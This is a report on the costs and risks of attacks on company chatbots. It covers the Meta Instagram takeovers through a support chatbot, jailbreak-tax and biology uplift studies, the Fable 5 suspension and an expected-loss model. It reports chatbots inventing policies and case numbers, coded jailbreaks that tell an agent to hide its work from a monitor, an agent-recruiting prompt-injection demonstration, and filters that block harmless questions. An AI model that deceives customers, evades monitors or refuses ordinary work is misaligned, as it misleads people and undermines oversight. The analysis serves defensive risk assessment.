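A tool like ChipotlAI Max could raise the cost much further, because a coding program sends requests far faster than a person can type them. Someone who sent 500 requests a day through such a tool, at 2,000 tokens each, would cost the company $10 a day. A hundred people doing the same would cost $1,000 a day, not counting the code the program sends to the model. An attacker could also send many requests just to run up the bill, which security specialists call a denial-of-wallet attack.

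Experts disagree about how many people would use company chatbots this way. Justin St-Maurice of Info-Tech Research Group told CIO that anyone can open a free ChatGPT account, which makes a company chatbot "probably the worst tool for this". Kale replied that free accounts limit complex questions, while company chatbots often have no limits and run more capable models. That may matter to heavy users, but most people with an occasional coding question have little reason to choose a company chatbot over a free account.

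The cost may not matter much to large companies. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO that most of them pay a fixed price or run their own models. *This problem might not need a solution* (2026), a column about CIO's report, suggests that a company might do best to ignore these users and concentrate on its customers. A small shop with a low spending limit is more exposed, because a few heavy users could use up the limit and leave the chatbot unable to answer anyone. Some of the silent chatbots that Kaya and colleagues found had used up their quotas, though nobody established why.

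A company can cap the length of each answer, but a cap may cut off answers to customers' complicated questions, and a determined user can split a task into smaller parts. The company can also have a second model check whether each question is relevant, but that costs money too. When a request costs two cents, some companies may spend more on preventing off-task use than they lose to it.

### Instagram accounts taken over through a support chatbot

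An incident at Meta was far more harmful than those in which chatbots gave rude answers or free code. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that on 31 May 2026 messages began to spread on Telegram about how to get Meta's AI support assistant to reset the passwords of other people's Instagram accounts. Attackers briefly put pro-Iranian images and messages on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force.

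Meta's AI support chatbot could add a new email address to an existing Instagram account as part of its normal work. According to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, it did so without checking that the person asking owned the account. The attacker could then reset the password and lock the owner out. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers also had to make their location appear to match the owner's, which ordinary consumer software can do.

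Meta told the attorney general of Maine that 20,225 accounts were compromised between 17 April and 31 May, according to All About Cookies' *Meta's AI Chatbot Handed Hackers Your Instagram Password. Here's What to Do*. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every password-reset link the tool had created. The company announced on 1 June that it had solved the problem, but attacks reportedly continued into the following day.

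Of these incidents, this one has the strongest evidence of serious harm, because Meta reported the number to a public authority. It is also the closest to a copy-and-paste attack, since people could follow instructions someone else had posted. But the attackers made a request that a genuine customer might make, and the system failed to check who was asking, so they did not need to break any safety training. De Ceukelaire's tests of customer-service agents exploited similar gaps in how companies identify customers.

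The dates also suggest that some attackers knew about the flaw for about six weeks before the instructions spread widely. Unlike pranksters, who publish a trick right away, people who want to steal accounts have good reason to keep it secret.

### Wrong answers to honest customers

Chatbots have also embarrassed companies without any attack. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by Anysphere, were being logged out when they switched devices. They wrote to customer support, and "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was an AI system that had invented the policy. Cursor co-founder Michael Truell apologised and said the company was investigating a fault that logged people out.

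Two similar cases occurred in 2026. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) describes an email from the toilet-paper company Who Gives A Crap in which a typing error listed the new price of $69.50 for 24 rolls instead of 48. When a customer questioned this, the company's AI agent confirmed the wrong quantity, and the company shut the agent down. In the other case, Facebook's support assistant told a customer that it had passed his problem to a human and gave him a case number. When he challenged it, the assistant admitted that it had made the number up.

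These customers asked reasonable questions and had no reason to expect a false answer. Stronger protection against prompt injection would not have helped them. For a company, such errors may be more serious than a prank, because an honest customer may act on what the chatbot says.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. He bought two flights at full price. Air Canada then refused the reduction because its policy did not allow applications after travel. In the small-claims decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

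It is doubtful whether the case involved a language model. *A Word of Caution*, a comment on the decision by the law firm McMillan, notes that the tribunal did not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The conversation also took place some weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The technology made no difference to the tribunal, which treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, like any other page.

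### Who answers for output that a user provoked

Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone false information that causes them a loss. He had to prove five things, and the table shows what the tribunal decided about each. The last column is an inference from the tribunal's reasoning about how someone who deliberately provoked a false answer might fare, since the tribunal was not deciding such a case.

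| What the claimant must show | Moffatt | Someone who provoked the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, because it was selling to a customer | Possibly, if the person was a real customer |
| The statement was false or misleading | Yes | Often yes |
| The company was careless | Yes, it did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate | Uncertain, and may depend on its safeguards |
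| The claimant reasonably relied on the statement | Yes, he had no reason to doubt it | Hard to show if the person told the chatbot what to say |
| The claimant lost money as a result | Yes, he paid more for his flights | Usually no |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, writing that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Those words are the tribunal's description of the argument, though news reports often attribute them to the airline.

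The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's reply linked to a page with the correct rule. The tribunal said that customers should not have to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms too, but that defence failed because it did not provide the relevant text.

The tribunal wrote that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, but it also found that the airline had been careless and that Moffatt's trust in the answer was reasonable. Fast Company's reading, that a business is fully responsible for every statement on its website, leaves out those two findings. A person who instructs a chatbot to agree with everything and then asks for a car for a dollar can hardly claim to have trusted the reply.

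Moffatt's case does not decide whether such an exchange forms a contract either, because the tribunal compensated him for a loss and did not have to decide whether the chatbot's answer was a binding promise. In a dispute about the car, a court would probably ask whether a reasonable person could have taken the offer seriously. Business Insider's reporter said the one-dollar deal was not legally binding. Fraser's 7% discount might be harder to dismiss on price alone, but he had pretended to be a manager to get it.

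The Moffatt decision would also carry limited weight in a harder case. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to other legal academics, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt represented himself, an employee represented Air Canada, and the airline offered little evidence.

An attack can also mislead someone other than the attacker. If a stranger plants a false discount code in a review and the chatbot repeats it to an honest customer, that customer did nothing to cause the error and is in much the same position as Moffatt. The company could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, but the argument would be weaker if it had let the chatbot read reviews without marking them as written by strangers.

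The user may also be liable. Lawyers told Gizmodo that using a public chatbot for unrelated tasks was unlikely to break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. One of them, Joseph DeMarco, compared it to taking too many free samples in a supermarket. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, thought Chipotle might have a claim against Dezendorf for breaking its terms of use, though it would struggle to show much damage. She thought his instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots carried a greater legal risk, because they were evidence of intent. Dezendorf told Gizmodo that what he had done was "definitely not legal".

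### What case reports leave out

A collection of successful attacks doesn't show how often attacks fail, because people post the funny answers and rarely mention the refusals that came before them. Fullpath's figure of 3,000 attempts is a rare exception, but it doesn't include the number of successes. The number of news stories doesn't show how common attacks are either, since one incident can produce many. The AI Incident Database lists eight reports under the Chevrolet case alone.

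Nobody knows how many incidents go unreported. A company may not notice off-task use, because its software records a coding request as a customer conversation. Gogia told CIO that most companies track the number of conversations and their total cost but can't tell which ones were related to the business. Other companies may notice incidents and not disclose them. All About Cookies quotes one victim's complaint that Meta did not contact Instagram users directly until the press had the story.

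The reports contain even less about lost business. Goldman writes of a "wave of cancellations" at Cursor, but says only that users reportedly cancelled and gives no number. CX Foundation found jokes rather than outrage in the comments about Chipotle and called the episode a minor embarrassment at most. DPD and the Chevrolet dealer attracted worldwide ridicule, yet none of the coverage gives sales or customer numbers from before and after the incidents. Measuring the damage would require those figures, which companies would have little reason to publish, and a way to separate the effect of a viral screenshot from everything else that affects sales.

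## Experiments on what a jailbroken model adds for someone who means harm

The list of chemical suppliers that Amazon's Rufus gave might not have helped a poisoner. A forbidden answer produces capability uplift only if it is correct, the recipient can use it, and it is better than what they could find otherwise.

Researchers have given jailbroken models exam questions to test whether their answers are correct, and have put beginners in a laboratory to see whether they can use a model's answers. How a jailbroken model compares with other sources of help became a political issue in June 2026, when the US government restricted a model because of a jailbreak.

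### Measuring the jailbreak tax on harmless questions

Judging whether a jailbroken model has given good instructions for a bomb takes expertise, and outsiders usually can't see what the same model would have written without its safety training. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke the models, and counted how many answers were right.

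The questions included 1,000 multiple-choice items on biology and 1,000 school maths problems. The simplest way to make a model refuse was to instruct it in the system prompt not to answer questions on the subject. With such a prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B refused to answer more than 99% of the maths problems. The researchers also trained some models on examples of refusals.

For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers relied on the model's existing safety training. They used another model to reword maths problems to mention bombs or drug trafficking, and Claude refused 93% of them. The odd wording could itself have caused mistakes, so the researchers made a second version about things like unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems that Claude could solve in that version.

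They defined the jailbreak tax as

tax = (*A* − *J*) / *A*

where *A* is the model's accuracy before anyone taught it to refuse, and *J* is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. Refusals don't count towards *J*, so an attack that rarely works can still have a tax of zero. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school problems. An attack with a tax of 91% would leave it solving about 8% of those it answered.

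That was the worst result in the main experiments, although the paper's abstract gives 92%. It came from an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until the first model answers. Other attacks barely reduced accuracy, including one that fills the prompt with examples of forbidden questions and answers. An attack's success rate did not predict the quality of the answers it got. On Claude, some attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, while accuracy fell by up to 26%.

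Part of the loss from rewriting probably comes from changes to the question. If the second model drops a number from a sum, even a perfect solver will get it wrong. But Nikolić and colleagues also found errors when the question was intact. One problem asks the model to compare the earnings of two workers, who are paid in kilograms of cargo. The model correctly found a difference of 20 kilograms when the cargo was harmless, but when the cargo was drugs, the jailbroken model explained its reasoning in detail and arrived at 7. A person who couldn't do the sum would have had no reason to doubt that answer.

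### How much the strongest models lose

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the larger models did not lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, reached a different conclusion about newer models. They work at Anthropic and tested only its Claude models.

The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks from published research, Anthropic's bug bounty programme and expert testers, including some at government institutes in Britain and the United States. Nineteen disguised the request in some kind of code, and the other nine used techniques such as role play. The researchers applied each jailbreak to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best score, since a real attacker would look for the wording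 that works best.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy when jailbroken. Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest effort setting, which lets it reason longest before answering. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the jailbroken scores averaged over the 28 jailbreaks.

| Subject of the questions | Haiku 4.5, no jailbreak | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, no jailbreak | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
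|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| DNA cloning | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

Most of Opus 4.6's average loss came from the cloning questions. On the other four sets, it lost only about 3.5%. An attacker would care more about the ability that remains than about the percentage lost, and at this setting the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher on every set than Sonnet 4.5, an older model, did without a jailbreak.

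Simple jailbreaks usually reduce a model's accuracy the least. Models tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text (a rank correlation of 0.69). For Sonnet 4 and the stronger models, role play and similar techniques generally reduced accuracy by less than 10%. So a person who pastes a role-play prompt from a forum would probably get most of the model's ability, if the prompt worked at all.

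The two studies may disagree about stronger models because they used different attacks. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested required the model to decode something, and Opus 4.5 could read codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Being better at decoding doesn't help a stronger model if an attack has changed the question. The studies also calculated accuracy differently. Nikolić and colleagues excluded refusals, while Zhu and colleagues included every question, so a reply with no answer lowered the score.

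The studies also disagree about whether jailbreaks reduce performance more on harder questions. In the Claude tests, the loss was larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Averaged over the models, it was 21.8% on graduate-level science and 12.0% on biosecurity knowledge. Nikolić and colleagues saw no such pattern in maths, where the loss from the rewriting attack was 91% on school problems and just over 80% on the hardest competition problems. Zhu and colleagues call their pattern suggestive because they used only five sets of questions.

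Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect measure of how much a model could help someone with a weapon. The options include the right answer, and a model that guesses among four will be right a quarter of the time. An attacker has to ask open questions, without a list of possible answers. Zhu and colleagues assume that a jailbreak reduces a model's performance about as much on harmful questions as on harmless ones, and that other companies' models would follow the same trend, but they tested neither assumption.

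A preliminary experiment suggests that jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. The researchers gave open-ended biology tasks to an agent that could search the web and delegate parts of the job to other agents. The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual training to refuse, and scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered the score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%.

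That figure could be too high or too low. The coded jailbreaks told the agent to keep its work in code so that a monitor could not read it, but on average it did so in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its messages, depending on the code. The agent might have lost more accuracy if it had complied fully. But it might lose less if an attacker designed a jailbreak specifically for such tasks.

Zhu and colleagues advise providers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe to release. The advice is inconvenient for Anthropic, which could otherwise have counted the tax as extra protection. The study measured the tax separately from whether a jailbreak works, and most of the 28 jailbreaks did not get past the filters on Anthropic's stronger models. A well-resourced attacker could still get past the filters and keep nearly all of a model's ability.

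### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

A model may do well in an exam and still be little help to someone doing the practical work. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. Nobody knew how much the model's ability to answer such questions would help a beginner in a laboratory.

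Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using language models.

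The participants then worked in the laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their tasks represented the main stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they made a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes. The core sequence of tasks was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Participants also had to pass a pipetting test and could attempt a measurement task. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

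The models ran without safety filters, so nobody needed a jailbreak. The trial therefore roughly measures what a beginner would have gained from jailbreaking the models of that time, if the jailbreak did not make their answers worse.

| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
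| Grew cells successfully, participants who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Four people with models and five without completed the core sequence. The group with models was 0.79 times as likely to succeed, but with so few successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models being a large disadvantage or a large benefit.

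The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without models and 40.4% with them. Far fewer did, and they calculated that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The main result doesn't prove that the models gave no help.

The results for growing cells look more favourable to the models, but the p-value of 0.025 is modest evidence of a benefit. Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit and give lower p-values than two-sided tests when the result points that way. They also tested several tasks, which makes it more likely that one would show a difference by chance.

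Because so few people completed the harder tasks, the researchers later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so the estimate carries less weight than the main result. Still, it suggests that the models of mid-2025 were unlikely to make such beginners several times as successful.

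The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This could matter outside the trial, since a person who gets further in eight weeks may finish with more time.

### Why the models did not help more

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but frequently suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The participants with models ordered their first materials sooner than the other group, but ordered the right ones about equally often. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may not know enough to notice a wrong answer or to ask a useful next question. The criminals' logs are consistent with this, since attackers' existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI.

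Participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so more conversation alone would probably not have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models came to think less of the models' help, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

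*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts before the results were known. According to Hong and colleagues, the respondents forecast that 12% of people would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how many beginners would succeed and how much AI would help, which is a reason to be cautious about estimates of uplift based only on expert opinion.

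The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided a laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some of the tasks. But an attacker could work for longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and find someone with training to help. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, so it can't show what a model adds for a trained biologist, who can check its answers and already knows how to use the equipment. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by one of the people behind the trial, recommends that researchers start developing trials for experts now. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect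 in the real world.

### Larger gains on a computer

Beginners gained much more in a study that required no laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), beginners worked through eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Beginners with models also beat experts with internet access on three of the four sets the experts had attempted.

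The models often did better alone than the beginners who used them, so the beginners were not getting the best available answers. Even so, the gain from using a model was much larger than in the laboratory. The two results are compatible because a participant at a computer only has to produce the right answer, while one in a laboratory also has to keep cells alive. Ratios of this kind can be large simply because the comparison group got very little right, so a ratio of 4.16 doesn't mean that a model makes someone four times as dangerous.

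The gap between the two studies also suggests that results from biology may be a poor guide to other kinds of harm. Someone who wants to break into a server can do all the work on a computer, so a model's answer is closer to the finished attack, and an agent may be able to carry it out.

GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes a similar shift in biology, with agents that can carry out parts of the design work that earlier models could only explain. Experts can use them to test many more designs than before. Providers have replaced the models of mid-2025 several times, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the models of 2026.

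### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

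Fortune (2026) reports that the Trump administration said it feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order followed a report of a jailbreak. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

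The concern was understandable, since a jailbreak that gave every Fable 5 user the abilities of Mythos 5 would have greatly increased what malicious users could do. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all other models and all but the most skilled human experts.

According to Anthropic, this jailbreak did not give an attacker anything that other models couldn't. The company tested other models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and many less capable ones found them too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the small Haiku 4.5, could write the code for the one exploit. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the order, had already described the vulnerabilities the company had seen as minor and previously known, and noted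 that other public models found them without any jailbreak.

If this is right, the jailbreak worked but gave an attacker almost nothing new. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. The government's decision to lift the restrictions gives it only limited support, because by then Anthropic had also added a filter against the method. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in the report, so it can't rule out that the same method would have worked for something weaker models could not do. However, Anthropic says that testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

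### Filters on the most dangerous subjects

Some of Fable 5's strongest safeguards are filters that Anthropic calls classifiers. These smaller AI systems check a conversation for signs of particular dangers, such as hacking or biological weapons, and block the reply if they find any.

Because no filter can perfectly separate harmful requests from harmless ones, Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that resemble dangerous ones but are probably harmless. This safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since an attack that gets slightly past the filter may reach only harmless material. Anthropic considers Amazon's jailbreak an attack of this kind.

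The margin for Fable 5 was wider than for any of the company's earlier models, and ordinary users noticed. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the launch, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. The filter Anthropic added after Amazon's report blocks the method in more than 99% of cases, but The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that it also rejects harmless programming requests more often.

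Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, while still barring work in areas such as virology and toxicology. If the company judged correctly which requests were safe, most of the requests it had been blocking were harmless.

Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The June proposal has four criteria:

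- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack
- how easily other people can find the method

A prompt that anyone can copy from a forum and use on the first attempt would score high on the last two criteria but, as Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak suggests, could still score low on the first. The proposal has no rule for combining the scores, so it doesn't determine whether a widely shared prompt that adds little is more serious than a secret one that adds a lot.

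## Embarrassing answers and capability uplift compared

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of its severity scale, with a rule for combining the scores on the four criteria into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak that gives an attacker no more capability than existing tools stays at level 0, even if anyone can find it and use it on the first attempt.

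The scale covers only help with cyberattacks, so a company can't use it to decide whether to worry more about such help or about a chatbot that swears at customers. To compare the two, the company has to consider how often each happens, how bad it is, who bears the loss and whether anyone can undo it.

### How often, how bad and who pays

Some harm falls between embarrassment and capability uplift. An attack can hurt a company's other customers by making its chatbot give them false answers or leak their data.

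| | Embarrassing answer | Harm to other customers | Capability uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often | Often reported | Reported less often, but one flaw can affect thousands of people | Apparently no confirmed case through a company chatbot |
| How bad | Usually ridicule and some repair work | Stolen accounts, lost money, exposed records | Anything from nothing to many deaths |
| Who bears the loss | The company | Customers first, then the company | Mostly strangers |
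| Whether anyone can undo it | Mostly, though the screenshot stays online | Partly | Often not |

Nobody has shown that DPD's swearing chatbot or Amazon's free recipes cost either company much. Sander Schulhoff, who runs competitions in attacking AI models, described a worse case in the December 2025 Lenny's Podcast episode *The coming AI security crisis (and what to do about it)*. According to the transcript, *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, users got a Twitter chatbot run by a company that promoted remote work to post threats against the president. The company shut the chatbot down and later seems to have gone out of business, but Schulhoff did not know whether the incident was the reason.

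Other customers can lose much more, even if the chatbot has no dangerous information to give. The attackers who used Meta's support chatbot to take over more than 20,000 Instagram accounts needed only a password reset. In the same interview, the host described an attack on the agents of ServiceNow, which sells business software. With ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection switched on, a researcher got a harmless-looking agent to recruit more powerful ones, which could change database records and email information to outsiders. Schulhoff said this might be the first case he had heard of that did actual damage. But the host was describing a researcher's demonstration, so the Instagram thefts a few months later are a clearer example of such damage.

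A company can restore an account or refund a payment, but it can't make a leaked address secret again. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan point out in their Schneier on Security essay that people are instinctively careful with irreversible actions and pause when something seems wrong. Language models lack these instincts, so an AI agent may approve a large refund where an employee would have asked a manager.

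The closest case to uplift that Schulhoff mentioned was the 2025 Tesla Cybertruck bombing in Las Vegas, which the perpetrator used ChatGPT to plan. Schulhoff did not know whether this took a jailbreak, and the answers may have contained only what a search engine would have found. ChatGPT is also the model provider's own product, so the case is weak evidence about chatbots on company websites.

### Calculating the expected loss

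A rough formula puts the risks on the same scale:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × share of successes that lead to harm × size of the harm

The third term is easy to overlook. The OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability*, an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor from May 2025, treats the dangerous text that researchers obtained from chatbots as harm that had already happened. In the formula, obtaining that text counts only as a success, and harm follows if somebody uses it.

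For uplift, the share of successes that matter is the share obtained by people who seriously intend to cause harm. The formula also needs one more factor, because some of these people would have caused the harm anyway:

expected loss from uplift = attempts × success rate × share of successes by serious attackers × added chance of harm × size of the harm

The added chance is the probability that the attacker causes the harm with the chatbot's help, minus the probability with the best alternative.

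The following example uses invented figures for one chatbot over a month. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates.

| | Embarrassment | Uplift, small added chance | Uplift, large added chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Success rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Successes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share that matter | 2% become public | 1 in 100,000 is by a serious attacker | 1 in 100,000 is by a serious attacker |
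| Added chance of harm | Does not apply | 0.0001 | 0.1 |
| Size of the harm | $50,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss | $50,000 | $50 | $50,000 |

In this example, the loss from embarrassing answers is a thousand times the loss from uplift if the added chance is 0.0001, and the two are equal if it is 0.1. Above 0.1, uplift is the larger risk. More attempts or a higher success rate would raise both losses by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking.

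The other invented figures do affect it. If one success in 10,000 came from a serious attacker, the two risks would already be equal at an added chance of 0.01. But of these figures, the added chance probably varies most between chatbots. It is zero if the attacker could get the same answer from a search engine, and it could be large if the model can do something no other available tool can. It is also hard to measure, and the results of the laboratory trial with beginners were consistent with either no benefit or a large one. The jailbreak tax can lower the added chance further, since a wrong answer may waste an attacker's time.

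Using the same success rate for both risks probably overstates the risk of uplift, because providers tend to guard the most dangerous subjects best. But serious attackers are probably more persistent than pranksters, so they may account for a larger share of the successes on well-guarded subjects.

The added chance also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw that month would have been severe, assuming, as Anthropic does, that no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

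Anthropic's scale adds scores, while the formula multiplies quantities. Anthropic calls its scale "logarithmic in spirit", and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the numbers they represent, so the two methods are similar. Zero has no logarithm, so the scale needs a separate rule for it. Scoring stops when a jailbreak adds nothing, which has the same effect as multiplying by zero.

The middle category of harm, exposure of customers' records, fits the original formula. Suppose, again with invented figures, that one successful attack in 1,000 exposes records and causes $2 million in damage. The expected loss is $100,000 a month, twice the expected loss from embarrassment. If the chatbot has no access to records, this loss is zero, so a company has far more control over this risk than over the other two.

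### What the averages hide

Two expected losses of $50,000 can be very different in practice. In the example, the company has about one embarrassing incident a month. With an added chance of 0.1, the billion-dollar harm happens on average once every 20,000 months (about 1,700 years), and uplift costs nothing the rest of the time.

That risk is small for one shop, but there are many chatbots. Kaya and colleagues' counts suggest that roughly 10,000 websites had a working chatbot from one of the 17 plugins they studied. If the invented figures with the large added chance applied to all of them, they would cause a billion-dollar disaster about every two months. Nobody has reported one, so at least one of those figures must be far too high for the chatbots of recent years. For example, many small websites surely get fewer than 1,000 attempts a month. With an added chance of 0.0001, the same 10,000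 chatbots would cause one disaster in about 170 years, which is consistent with the lack of reports. But the lack of reported disasters with past models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

A rare disaster should arguably also count for more than its average harm, because a company can recover from a bad month but no payment brings back someone who has died. However, tiny probabilities are very hard to estimate. If the estimates of the share of serious attackers, the added chance and the size of the harm are each ten times too high, the result is a thousand times too high.

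The company that runs the chatbot would pay little of the billion dollars. If it considered only its own losses, it would spend money on preventing rude answers and almost none on preventing uplift, even if the total expected losses from each were equal. Legal liability could change that, but it is uncertain even for model providers. GZERO Media described a hacker who got ChatGPT to explain how to make explosives by telling it they were playing a game in a fantasy world, and noted that it was unclear whether anyone would be liable for a chatbot that publishes such instructions.

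### The argument from alternatives

A shop usually rents its chatbot's model from a provider that also sells access to the public. Anyone who can jailbreak the model on the shop's website can probably jailbreak it elsewhere. So even if the model greatly increases what an attacker can do, the shop's chatbot adds almost nothing further.

This argument depends on what one compares the chatbot with. A provider deciding whether to release a model should compare the world with and without it, but a shop deciding whether to put the model on its website should compare its chatbot with the other ways of reaching the same model or an equally good one.

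Suppose, again with invented figures, that a serious attacker has a 2% chance of causing the harm with freely available tools and a 12% chance with a strong model rented from its provider, so the model adds ten percentage points. If the shop's chatbot runs on the same model and only saves the attacker some trouble, it might raise the chance to 12.01%. The chatbot itself then adds 0.01 percentage points, or a probability of 0.0001, which gives the expected loss of $50 in the earlier example.

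Other providers' models can also serve as alternatives. Simon Willison (2026), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a small test he ran in February 2025 on the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anthropic had put new filters on a Claude model, and 183 people had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Anthropic then opened a similar challenge to the public. Willison pasted one of its questions, about safety precautions when handling a nerve agent, into DeepSeek's chatbot, which answered confidently and added a disclaimer.

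For that question, an attacker didn't need to get past Claude's filters. But Willison tried only one question and did not report checking the answer. Safety precautions are also less dangerous than instructions for making the substance. A weak safeguard at one provider doesn't show that the same help is available for every request.

### Objections to the argument

A visitor to a shop's website usually needs no account and pays nothing, while a provider may know its users' names or card details and can ban them. This difference matters little to someone who can open a free account elsewhere or download an open-weight model, but a great deal to someone the provider has banned. In the invented example, if the provider closes the attacker's account and no equally strong model is available, the best alternative falls from 12% to 2%. The shop's chatbot then adds about ten percentage points, and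 the expected loss rises from $50 to about $50,000.

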